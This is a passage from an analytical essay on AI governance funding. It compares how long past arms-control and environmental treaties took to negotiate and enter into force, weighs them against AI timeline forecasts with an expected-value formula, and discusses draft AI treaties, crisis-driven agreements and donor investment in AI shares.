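Two of the seven treaties followed a crisis within a year, the test ban after the Cuban missile crisis and the notification convention after Chernobyl. The other five fit this pattern less well. Governments set their 1987 target for a protocol on CFCs two months before anyone published news of the ozone hole. China's first nuclear test came almost two years before the deadlock over the NPT began to ease. After the gassing of Halabja, the chemical weapons talks in Geneva went a year without significant political progress. A crisis can also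 end talks, as the shooting down of the U-2 did in 1960.

Changes of leader explain some of the dates that crises do not. Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a leadership transition or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA nine months after Stalin's death. The Soviet position on chemical weapons began to shift within a year of Gorbachev taking power in March 1985. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, talks on nuclear missiles, which had often been slow, also sped up as the Cold War was ending.

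New leaders also often drop talks their predecessors started. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, found this pattern in US and Canadian attempts to negotiate preferential trade agreements between 1980 and 2020. Justin Trudeau halted Canada's talks with Japan after seven rounds and with India after ten. The two findings are compatible because new leaders are less attached to old positions, which helps when those positions caused the deadlock but hurts when they kept the talks going.

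Neither crises nor new leaders are much use for prediction. Both are common, and most of them produce no treaty.

### How many governments had to agree

Talks among fewer countries finish sooner. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average to negotiate. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of countries cuts the chance of finishing in any given month by about 36%, and that including countries from more than one region halves that chance. World trade rounds also grew longer as more countries took part. The first, in 1947, took 23 countries six months, and the one that ended in 1994 took 123 countries 91 months. Negotiators also added new subjects over those decades, so the growing number of countries explains only part of the increase.

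Diplomats usually avoided this problem in the security treaties by letting a few governments draft the text. Twelve countries agreed on the IAEA Statute in eight weeks before 82 approved it, two wrote most of the NPT, and three wrote the test ban. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, as long as the largest consumers of CFCs were among them. The notification convention is an exception. Experts from 62 countries drafted it in four weeks, but it required little of any country.

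Needing only a few decisive governments to agree does not help if one of them refuses. The Baruch Plan depended on two, and it failed. Negotiators can avoid that risk by proceeding without the decisive governments, and can then finish quickly. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN committee voted in October 2016 for talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. States adopted the text by 122 votes to 1 in July 2017, less than nine months later, and it entered into force in January 2021. The countries that have nuclear weapons stayed away, so the treaty binds only countries without them. An AI treaty among countries without leading AI companies could be just as quick, but would probably do little to restrain those companies.

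### What governments had to give up

Of the explanations considered here, the one that best fits the seven cases is that agreements took longer when they required more of governments. The notification convention essentially required governments to notify others of nuclear accidents, and it placed no limits on reactors. The test ban allowed underground tests. Most members of the NPT promised not to acquire a weapon that they neither had nor were building. The CWC required states to destroy existing weapons and admit inspectors to private factories, and it took by far the longest. This ranking of how much each treaty required may be biased, because anyone who makes it already knows how long each treaty took.

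Biological and chemical weapons offer a cleaner test, because the same diplomats began work on both at about the same time. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons, which armies valued less, within three years of Britain's 1969 draft treaty, but took another twenty years to ban chemical weapons.

Substitutes make it easier for governments to give something up, even before they are ready. In 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, although many uses still had no replacement. Some substitutes were political, such as the seat on a NATO planning group that West Germany accepted instead of a share in a nuclear fleet.

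Open-ended agreements also take longer to negotiate. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to the "shadow of the future": the longer the terms will bind a government, the more it gains by holding out for better ones. West Germany and Italy resisted a permanent NPT but accepted one with a 25-year term.

The evidence from trade deals is mixed. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* found that agreements with more provisions beyond ordinary tariff cuts took significantly longer to negotiate and to ratify, but Moser and Rose found no clear effect from covering services as well as goods. The results may differ because a deal can mention services and require almost nothing, while a count of extra provisions better reflects what governments must change at home.

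The Council of Europe's AI convention asks very little of governments, yet it is still not in force two and a half years after ministers adopted it. Undemanding terms seem to speed up agreement on a text without giving governments much reason to ratify it. Negotiators of narrow agreements also seldom return quickly to what they left out. Thirty-three years passed between the ban on nuclear tests in the air and a text that banned them underground.

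### From a text to an effect

Ratification times vary almost as much as negotiation times. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists about fifty treaties with their dates. The median time from text to entry into force is 3.6 years for the intellectual property treaties and 1.9 years for the others. (The list gives 2009 for the landmine treaty, which took effect in 1999, but this error hardly changes the median.) The AI convention has already taken longer than 1.9 years.

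Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured how long European countries took to accept 61 environmental treaties between 1972 and 1992. The average was 4.2 years, with 2.5 for treaties on the atmosphere and 5.2 for those on river and sea pollution. She suggests that the atmospheric treaties benefited from heavier press coverage, more lobbying by campaigners and more input from scientists. Her figures also suggest that the kind of public concern matters, since countries whose citizens worried more about climate change accepted treaties sooner, while those whose citizens worried more about local drinking water accepted them later. These correlations cover at most fifteen or so countries, so they can support only a guess.

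The rules for entry into force can matter more than public feeling. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took eight years to enter into force (Nazarova, 2022, *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*). It needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's emissions, and the United States withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 entered into force in eleven months. Nazarova warns that delays in ratification can make a successfully negotiated treaty arrive too late to help.

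Governments have occasionally skipped ratification. Johnson (2013), in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, describes the "presidential nuclear initiatives" of 1990–91, in which the American and Soviet presidents made deep cuts in their short-range nuclear weapons through coordinated unilateral declarations. Britain and France then made their own cuts, though neither had formally taken part. Skipping ratification saved time, but no treaty bound either side to the cuts, and neither could send inspectors to confirm them.

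Entry into force does not guarantee an effect either. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties and pooled the 82 of higher quality. They concluded that treaties outside trade and finance have mostly failed to achieve their aims, and they doubt the value of such treaties when there is no means of enforcing them. In a summary for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for democratic world institutions, they add that successful treaties work mainly by spreading norms among governments. Studies of the moment a treaty took legal effect found no change.

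This finding is a reason not to treat entry into force as the end goal. It applies less clearly to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-members, and the CWC, which has inspectors, because the review casts most doubt on treaties without such measures. Researchers also have trouble estimating the effect of a treaty that every country has joined, because there are no non-members left for comparison. The AI convention has no penalties or inspectors, so the review's doubts apply to it in full.

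### The treaties that are missing

People cite these four precedents because each produced a treaty or an institution that still exists. Diplomats have also spent years on treaties that never took effect.

Governments opened the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty for signature in September 1996, forty-two years after Nehru called for a halt to testing, though the formal talks took less than three years. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several, including China, India, Pakistan and the United States, have not. The drafters chose states with nuclear reactors so that no country able to build a bomb could stay outside, but this gave each of the 44 a veto.

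The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system is already operating, although the treaty is not in force. The organisation preparing for the treaty has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and the stations detected North Korea's nuclear tests. The stages in the table can therefore happen in a different order, and a verification body can operate decades before its treaty takes effect.

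The members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, with the Chemical Weapons Convention's new inspection rules as a model. In 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, wrote a complete compromise text, the method that had finished the chemical weapons treaty nine years earlier. The American government rejected it that July, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. The talks collapsed by the end of the year because a tested model and a skilled chairman could not make up for the opposition of a government whose support was essential.

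Other attempts failed or stalled. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, examines two of them. Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 would have let each superpower photograph the other's territory from the air, but the Soviet government refused. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 worked for a time and then failed. In 1995 the members of the NPT called for talks on a ban on producing bomb material, but there is still no treaty.

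Nobody keeps a full count of failed security talks, but Konken's trade data suggest that leaving out failures might lower the average length of talks. Of 68 attempts, 31 failed, which she defined as at least eighteen months without a meeting and no plan to meet in the next twelve. The failed talks lasted 36.6 months on average and involved about ten parties, while the rest lasted 21.8 months and involved three.

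Suppose a government starts again after every failure, and each new attempt has the same chance of success. There are 31 failures for every 37 successes, or 0.84 failures per success, so the expected time to an agreement is 21.8 + 0.84 × 36.6, or about 52 months. That is more than twice the 22 months one would estimate from the successes alone.

Trade deals differ from arms control in many ways, and these talks were mostly between two partners. Konken and Lee (2020), in *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs*, found a lower failure rate for investment treaties, 31% for the United States and 34% for Canada. Security talks may well fail more often than trade or investment talks. Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare in history, though that could also be because governments seldom attempt it.

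These cases also include no agreements that took effect and then collapsed. In June 2003 the IAEA reported on secret nuclear activities in Iran, and Iran and six world powers took twelve years to agree on limits. The deal was narrow, had American, Russian and Chinese support, and dealt with a danger that all three took seriously. The United States left in May 2018, less than three years after the deal was reached.

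### Whether an urgent case would be quicker

But the waits in the table may be longer than an urgent case needs, because senior politicians had other priorities for most of those years. The chemical weapons talks felt urgent only in their last year or so, and the Soviet leadership turned to the NPT's article on inspections only when the Americans forced the issue. The fastest agreements came when heads of government took a direct interest, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1963. AI already receives that kind of attention, with Trump and Xi discussing it in person in September and November 2026.

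Urgency did not help in 1946, however. Few governments doubted that the atomic bomb was the most important problem in the world, so neither great power would give up its bomb or the chance to build one. The qualities that make a technology urgent to control also make it hard to give up. Leicht applies this to AI, where verification would give outsiders access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and to training processes that both the American and Chinese governments have begun to guard. He thinks researchers have shown that verification is technically possible, but not that suspicious governments would tolerate it.

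Leaving out failures is the better supported of the two biases. The trade data measure its effect, and the two abandoned weapons treaties are further evidence for it. The evidence that urgency makes treaties quicker comes mainly from the test ban and the Chernobyl conventions, which succeeded by avoiding inspections. The historical waits are therefore more likely to be too short than too long for an AI treaty with inspectors. They are probably too long for an agreement to report accidents or keep a communication channel open, because a frightened government can accept such terms in months.

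## Calculating when long-lead work is in time

A treaty that takes twelve years to work is in time only if transformative AI takes longer than that. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so a funder has to weigh what the treaty is worth if it comes in time against what it is worth if it comes too late:

expected value = p × V + (1 − p) × R

Here p is the chance that transformative AI arrives after the work has taken effect. V is the value of the work if it is in time, and R is its value if it is late. Because p covers only timing, V has to be discounted for every other way the work can fail, including the talks collapsing. If a treaty would be worth 200 units and governments have a 50% chance of concluding it, V is 100.

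### A book and a treaty

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, and wait for readers to act on it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within those five years. If a late book is worth nothing, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. Ord used to think there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight. He might still regret the years spent if the book came too late, but a 1 in 5 chance of that does not make writing it a bad bet.

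Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance that it arrives sooner and a 10% chance that it arrives later. With the book example, this gives four values of p: 90% for work that needs three years, 80% for five, 50% for twelve and 10% for a hundred.

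On Ord's forecast, a twelve-year effort to secure a treaty therefore keeps about half its value. The median of the seven treaties compared in the previous section took between seven and nine and a half years from first proposal to entry into force. At that pace, an AI treaty proposed today would take effect between early 2034 and mid-2036 and would have a better than even chance of being in time. At the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would take effect in 2055 and its chance of being in time would be between 10% and 50%.

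Lead times are uncertain too, so p should be an average over the possible lead times. A funder who thought a treaty equally likely to need five years or twelve would use 65%, the average of 80% for five years and 50% for twelve.

Ord thinks everyone's forecast should be about this wide, because well-informed people disagree by decades and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Even people known for early dates have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a median of 2030 for when AI would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work, but he left a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The table shows the chance that work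 is in time on Ord's forecast and on Kokotajlo's.

| Work takes effect by | Ord | Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | About 90% | 72% |
| January 2033 | Between 50% and 80% | 37% |
| January 2037 | Just over 50% | 24% |

The next presidential term is the most likely one in Kokotajlo's forecast, but a funder who planned only for that term would ignore the other 65% of the probability.

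### Different milestones, newer forecasts

The two columns differ partly because of their definitions. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would reach a capability, while Ord forecast when it would have an effect on the world, because he expects plans to be badly disrupted after that point. A company could have an AI that outperforms every expert some time before science moves twice as fast.

Kokotajlo's figures are also out of date. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revise their estimates every few months. In April, his median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A leading company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,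 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

The larger change came on 10 November. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up this large so soon less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. With AI at that level, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to the milestone in Kokotajlo's column. On that forecast, work that takes effect in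 January 2028 has a 35–65% chance of being in time, and later work has a lower chance.

Other recent forecasts vary widely. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that he now expects it in 2028 or 2029, though he has acknowledged using urgent language partly to get governments to pay attention. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, notes that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a much later date and uses a demanding definition of AGI.

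| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI research team that outperforms the best human one | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over the world, doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
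| Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, reported by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, reported by Lee | AI that beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |

The November forecasts deserve serious weight, but they rest largely on one estimate about one company. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the forecasters say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two.

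*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) disputes the whole approach, using data from inside OpenAI and Google on the research tasks AI completes in ordinary work. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's measurements predicted. Real work is messier than a test a computer can mark, so these data are a good reason to distrust extrapolations from such tests. They are weaker evidence against METR's November estimate, which concerned the pace of a company's progress.

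A funder who cannot settle this dispute can mix the forecasts, as Ord suggests doing with expert views. If she gives 50% weight to AI arriving before any long effort could finish and 50% to Ord's forecast, a twelve-year effort has a 25% chance of being in time, almost the same as Kokotajlo's earlier figure for work finished by January 2037. So for a decade-long effort, a p of about 24% is still reasonable for a funder who takes the early forecasts seriously without being sure of them.

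The forecasts for 2027 also assume that nobody slows development on purpose. If companies agreed to a pause, or governments imposed one, p would rise for every slower project. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The pause could be arranged faster and would give negotiators more time to reach the agreement.

### How much of the value comes from slow worlds

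The strong claim that governance work pays off only if AI arrives slowly assumes that the work is worth nothing if a treaty comes too late. Suppose a treaty is worth 100 if it is in time, and the chance of that is 24%. If the work is still worth 10 when the treaty is late, the expected value is 24 + 0.76 × 10 = 31.6, and 76% of it comes from cases where AI arrives slowly enough for the treaty to be in time. If the work is still worth 50, the expected value is 24 + 0.76 × 50 = 62, and only 39% comes from those cases.

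The table gives the expected value for several chances of being in time, with the share that comes from slow worlds.

| Chance of being in time | Residual value 0 | Residual value 10 | Residual value 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 (100%) | 82 (98%) | 90 (89%) |
| 50% | 50 (100%) | 55 (91%) | 75 (67%) |
| 37% | 37 (100%) | 43 (85%) | 69 (54%) |
| 24% | 24 (100%) | 32 (76%) | 62 (39%) |

Fast and slow worlds contribute equally to expected value when p × V = (1 − p) × R, or R = V × p / (1 − p). When p is 24%, the residual value R at which this happens is about 32. If R is higher, most of the expected value comes from worlds in which the treaty is late. When p is 50% or more, slow worlds supply at least half of the expected value unless the work is worth more late than in time.

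The people who expect AI soonest have the most reason to think that long efforts will finish too late. If they fund one anyway, most of its value to them may come from what it produces before it finishes, such as usable drafts or trained inspectors. They should therefore care more than others about how a grant is designed, and prefer one that produces these early to one that produces nothing until the treaty is signed.

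The same figures determine how much more valuable a slow project must be to beat a quick one. If its residual value is zero, it must be worth 1/p times as much, which is twice as much at 50% and a little over four times at 24%. If its residual value is half its full value, the multiple at 24% falls to about 1.6. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. A funder could compare grants the same way, though a treaty seldom depends on one grant as much as a book depends on its writer.

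### Which years matter most

Governments and companies will make some important decisions before transformative AI arrives and others after. *Timelines to what? A proposal*, an essay in the newsletter Multiplier, therefore suggests asking when the decisions that matter most will fall, rather than using the arrival of the technology as a convenient deadline. It cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who places 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. These shares fall noticeably later than his dates for AI capabilities. A treaty that takes effect at the start of 2037 would be in time for 40% of what matters, compared with 24% if judged by his capability dates. The later dates help agreements that can still work after transformative AI arrives, but not a ban on building it.

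The essay then weights the periods by leverage, tripling the weight of the years before 2029 and dividing the weight of the years after 2036 by three. The four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the 2037 treaty would be in time for only 13%.

This reverses the result of the essay's example, a two-year master's degree in 2027–28 that makes someone 40% more effective in policy work until 2036. With Greenblatt's shares, the student gives up 15 points of impact while studying and gains 18 afterwards (40% of the sum of 25 and 20). With the weighted shares, she gives up 44 and gains about 17.

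The argument for weighting early years so heavily is that few people are working on the problem now, and they know which companies and governments are involved, so they can aim their work better. Later, more people will help and the situation will have changed. But there is little evidence for the weights. The essay adapts them from a 2024 survey that asked a somewhat different question, and says they may be "totally wrong".

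Forethought argues that work aimed at short timelines does not clearly do the most good. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if the future it protects is better. Two Forethought members each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, leaving enough people with good values in charge, and avoiding later failures of judgement or bargaining. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. By these estimates, the future is worth about 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is by 2027.

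That percentage sets a threshold for choosing which world to work on, and does not measure the value of governance work itself. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should work on the 2027 world instead only if she could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may meet this threshold, but doubts that funders can, because money is hard to spend well without time to hire and train people. It therefore advises funders working on takeover risk to focus on worlds closer to 2035, and people trying to improve the future in other ways to look ten or more years ahead.

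The numbers are rough. Forethought describes several as guesses and says that on another day the estimates might have favoured short timelines. The estimate that the 2035 future is 55–90% better than the 2045 one also seems to contain an arithmetic error. One member's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the appendix gives 0.14. Using 0.16 lowers the top of the range to about 75%.

The reasoning about institutions is more useful to someone funding a treaty. If AI automates research late, Forethought expects it to improve more gradually afterwards. If each improvement is hard to make, both reaching that point and improving beyond it take longer. AI may also speed up software research, where the feedback loop is fastest, before it speeds up chip design and manufacture. Slower change gives institutions more warning before they need a solution. It also gives officials time to use AI systems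 that are still under human control to analyse problems and draft responses. Forethought thinks this helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to avoid once they saw them coming, such as a pandemic or a major war.

In the formula, this makes V larger in slow worlds and the work more likely to be in time. But in slow worlds more governments and donors will have noticed the problem, so a given grant may add less. China is also more likely to lead in slow worlds, which would change the bargain a treaty has to strike. A treaty proposed now and moving at the historical pace would take effect around the time that Forethought advises funders to focus on, so it would have little margin for delay.

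### Starting now or waiting

If slow projects help mainly when AI arrives late, a funder might do better to postpone them. One participant in the forum thread that Delaney started argued that people should do short-term work first and turn to the rest if there is a "later". The participant reasoned that short-term work has to happen now if AI arrives soon, and that little is lost by starting long-term work later if AI arrives late.

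Forethought replies that not all such work can be "costlessly deferred". Kokotajlo's earlier figures can be used to estimate the loss from waiting. Suppose a treaty effort takes six years and is worth 100 units if it is in time. If it begins in January 2027, it finishes in January 2033 and has a 37% chance of being in time. If the funder waits four years to see whether AI arrives, it finishes in January 2037 and the chance falls to 24%, so waiting loses 13 units of expected value. But waiting saves the money if AI arrives by January 2031, which has about a 50% chance. Starting now is therefore better if half the cost of the effort is less than 13 units, which means the whole cost is less than about a quarter of the treaty's value. Any residual value strengthens the case for starting, since a funder who waited gets none of it when AI arrives early.

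If AI has not arrived by 2031, a six-year effort started then will have roughly a 48% chance of being in time (24 out of 50), compared with 37% for one started today, so waiting will look wise to a funder who did it. But in about half of all cases AI will have arrived by then, and no funder will be in that position. The November forecasts make waiting look better still, because they raise the chance that money spent now is wasted, at least where the residual value is small.

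The argument for waiting also assumes that there will be a clear sign that AI is developing slowly. Ord doubts this. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only hasty responses are possible. Some work also grows over time in a way that later spending cannot make up for. One of Ord's examples is Giving What We Can, which he helped start in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income and which now has more than 10,000 members. Another is the field of AI governance. When he met Allan Dafoe, one of the field's founders, ten years ago, he did not know what "AI governance" meant.

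However, some parts of treaty work are better left until later. Ord notes that by 2035 the leading companies, the main technology and the government in Washington may all be different, so he is less keen on plans tailored to today. A treaty clause that limits a particular kind of chip could be useless in ten years. Training people to inspect data centres, or bringing American and Chinese specialists together often enough for them to trust one another, takes years whatever the technology. A funder can start developing the people and methods now and leave the thresholds to the negotiators.

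### Donors who hold AI shares

A donor's investments affect this choice, because some of the money for AI safety and governance is in AI companies. Forethought expects donors in that field to be fairly rich if AI arrives soon, but unable to spend most of the money well in time. If AI arrives later, today's leading companies may lose their lead or their share prices may crash.

A donor who holds such shares and puts off long-term grants until AI proves slow could therefore have less money just when those grants become worth making. Suppose she has $10 million in AI shares, which would triple in value if AI progresses quickly and halve if it progresses slowly. If she waits, she would have $5 million for treaty work in the slow scenario, where that work is most likely to be in time. She can avoid this by making the grants now, or by moving the money set aside for them into investments that depend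 less on AI.

Some donors have considered the opposite strategy, mission hedging, which means buying assets that rise in value when a problem gets worse, so that they have more money when it does the most good. Michael Dickens tested this for AI in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, using data up to April 2022. He was 70% confident that donors concerned with AI safety should not shift more of their money into such a hedge.

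His main reason was that AI shares follow AI progress only loosely. He found a correlation of about 0.2 between an industry's revenue and its share returns, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they move in perfect step. An index of semiconductor companies tracked AI's performance on tests hardly better than the American stock market as a whole did. He thought a carefully chosen portfolio might reach 0.5 at most.

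Dickens assumes that a basket of AI shares has a volatility of 25% a year. In a year when AI progress is one standard deviation faster than expected, the shares would on average return an extra 0.2 × 25 = 5 percentage points. He uses the same figure to illustrate the cost of the hedge. If a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money is expected to earn 5 points more than the AI shares, the hedge only breaks even in such a year.

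The result depends on how he models the usefulness of money. Under his main assumption, money becomes steadily more useful as AI progress speeds up, and hedging sometimes wins. To beat a portfolio of the world's shares and bonds, hedging needs a correlation of about 0.25 if AI progress varies a lot from year to year (20% volatility), or 0.5 if it is steadier (10%). Hedging loses to a portfolio that he expects to earn more, even on optimistic assumptions. In another model he tried, where wealth simply grows until AI arrives, hedging lost with every reasonable set of numbers.

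Dickens allows for exceptions. Hedging looks better for donors who cannot borrow to invest, and it would pay off if AI progress suddenly sped up while there was still time to spend the gains. A donor who thinks the market underestimates AI might also buy AI shares, but Dickens counts that as ordinary investing for profit.

The correlation estimate is probably the most outdated. In 2022 few companies worked only on AI, and Dickens noted that AI research did not yet drive Google's share price. AI shares may now follow AI progress more closely, which would help a donor who wants more money if AI progresses quickly, such as one who funds technical safety research.

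A closer link between AI share prices and AI progress is a drawback for someone who funds treaties, because the shares would return the most when a new treaty effort has the least time to finish. That donor has a reason to hold fewer AI shares than other investors. If she already holds many, she has a reason to sell some while prices are high and fund the slow work first.

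## What governance work is worth if no treaty comes in time

A treaty effort that runs out of time may still leave behind draft texts, inspection methods, trained officials, legal powers or company rules. If AI advances quickly, these are worth something only if people or offices already in place can use them within a year or two. A draft treaty is useful only if several governments want to sign one, while an inspection method may need only one agency with something to inspect. Two products of the same grant can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are without a treaty.

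### Draft treaties

Draft treaties take little more than a few researchers' time to write, and diplomats can use them as soon as they exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the full version of MIRI's proposal. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task), possibly for decades.

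The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out training runs of a size that companies have already completed. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building. The agreement would also restrict research on training methods, because better methods let small runs produce more capable models.

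Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not exist. They also warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They repeated these caveats in the July 2026 conference version. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that members of both houses of Congress have asked what legislation would help, so there is some demand for concrete text. MIRI calls the numbers in the draft its best guesses. It is also working on smaller first steps that would keep a later halt possible.

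Other drafts take different approaches. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposes a moratorium above a set amount of computing. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes treaty text for a joint project, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, with a monopoly on building AGI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes audits of the largest projects, overseen by a network of national safety institutes. These designs are hard to reconcile, but having several drafts is useful when nobody knows which danger will lead governments to negotiate.

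### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (March 2026), argues that binding coordination on the most advanced AI is close to impossible for now. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it chooses, so it gains little from a treaty. China can't accept checks that show outsiders its model weights. Many other countries want access to AI more than they want strict rules.

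The authors think rapid progress may become possible only when doing nothing costs too much, for example after AI failures freeze financial markets or people lose control of a system. A crisis weakens those who would normally block a decision, until public attention moves on. They examine three earlier crises:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** Banks failed in all the major economies at once, and experts understood how the trouble spread. Governments agreed on stricter capital rules for banks and turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.
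- **WannaCry.** In May 2017 this malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but few international rules followed because no institution had the authority to make them.
- **COVID-19.** The pandemic killed more than 7 million people by the official count, yet produced little or no lasting international machinery. Governments disputed its origin, and the World Health Organization was already weak.

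Of the paper's cases, only the financial crisis led to strong international rules. The cases were chosen for their variety, so this is not an estimate of how often a crisis produces such rules. The paper concludes that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. A strong response is also more likely when the harm is obvious and affects all the major powers alike. A cyberattack that Washington blamed on a Chinese AI system would not meet that last condition.

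Their main advice on treaties is to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements. Governments would settle the main obligations and wording in advance, divide the text into modules that they can match to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. Their example is the American-led draft on HFCs, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment. That case shows that a draft can stay usable for years, but governments did not adopt Kigali in response to a sudden disaster. Kigali also amended a treaty that already had members, a secretariat and a fund, and AI has no such treaty.

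The advice also seems to depend on the agreement that the paper describes as out of reach, since rival governments would have to settle the main obligations beforehand. The paper replies that accepting a draft does not bind governments, so they can leave enforcement and cost-sharing until later. It suggests the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a place for informal talks. The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in May 2027 (Fathom, *What makes a country ready to govern AI?*). The paper also points out that some institutions can prepare without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

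Leicht, who also expects agreements to come only after a crisis, doubts that most existing proposals will be useful then. Many assume lengthy institution-building and suit a political mood that will have passed. The crisis might be an engineered pathogen, an arms race that has become too expensive, or mass migration after AI destroys jobs, and a cap on training runs would do nothing about migration. He also thinks most foreign ministries have not grasped what is at stake. When the United States published a plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, India and the European Union hardly contested their places.

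He therefore wants researchers to imagine many triggers and keep modular proposals ready, worded in the language of the officials who would handle each trigger. He also wants more outreach to countries that often host or broker negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar. MIRI's agreement is harder to break into parts, because a cap on training does little unless somebody also tracks the chips, though MIRI describes a staged version.

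Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that a suitable crisis comes early enough, and a 25% chance that leaders then use the prepared text. If the resulting emergency agreement is worth 60, where a full treaty in time is worth 100, the draft's residual value is 0.4 × 0.25 × 60 = 6. For a funder who gives a treaty a 24% chance of coming in time, the residual value would have to be about 32 for late cases to matter as much as timely ones. Because 6 is far below that, a funder with these estimates would need other products to make up the difference.

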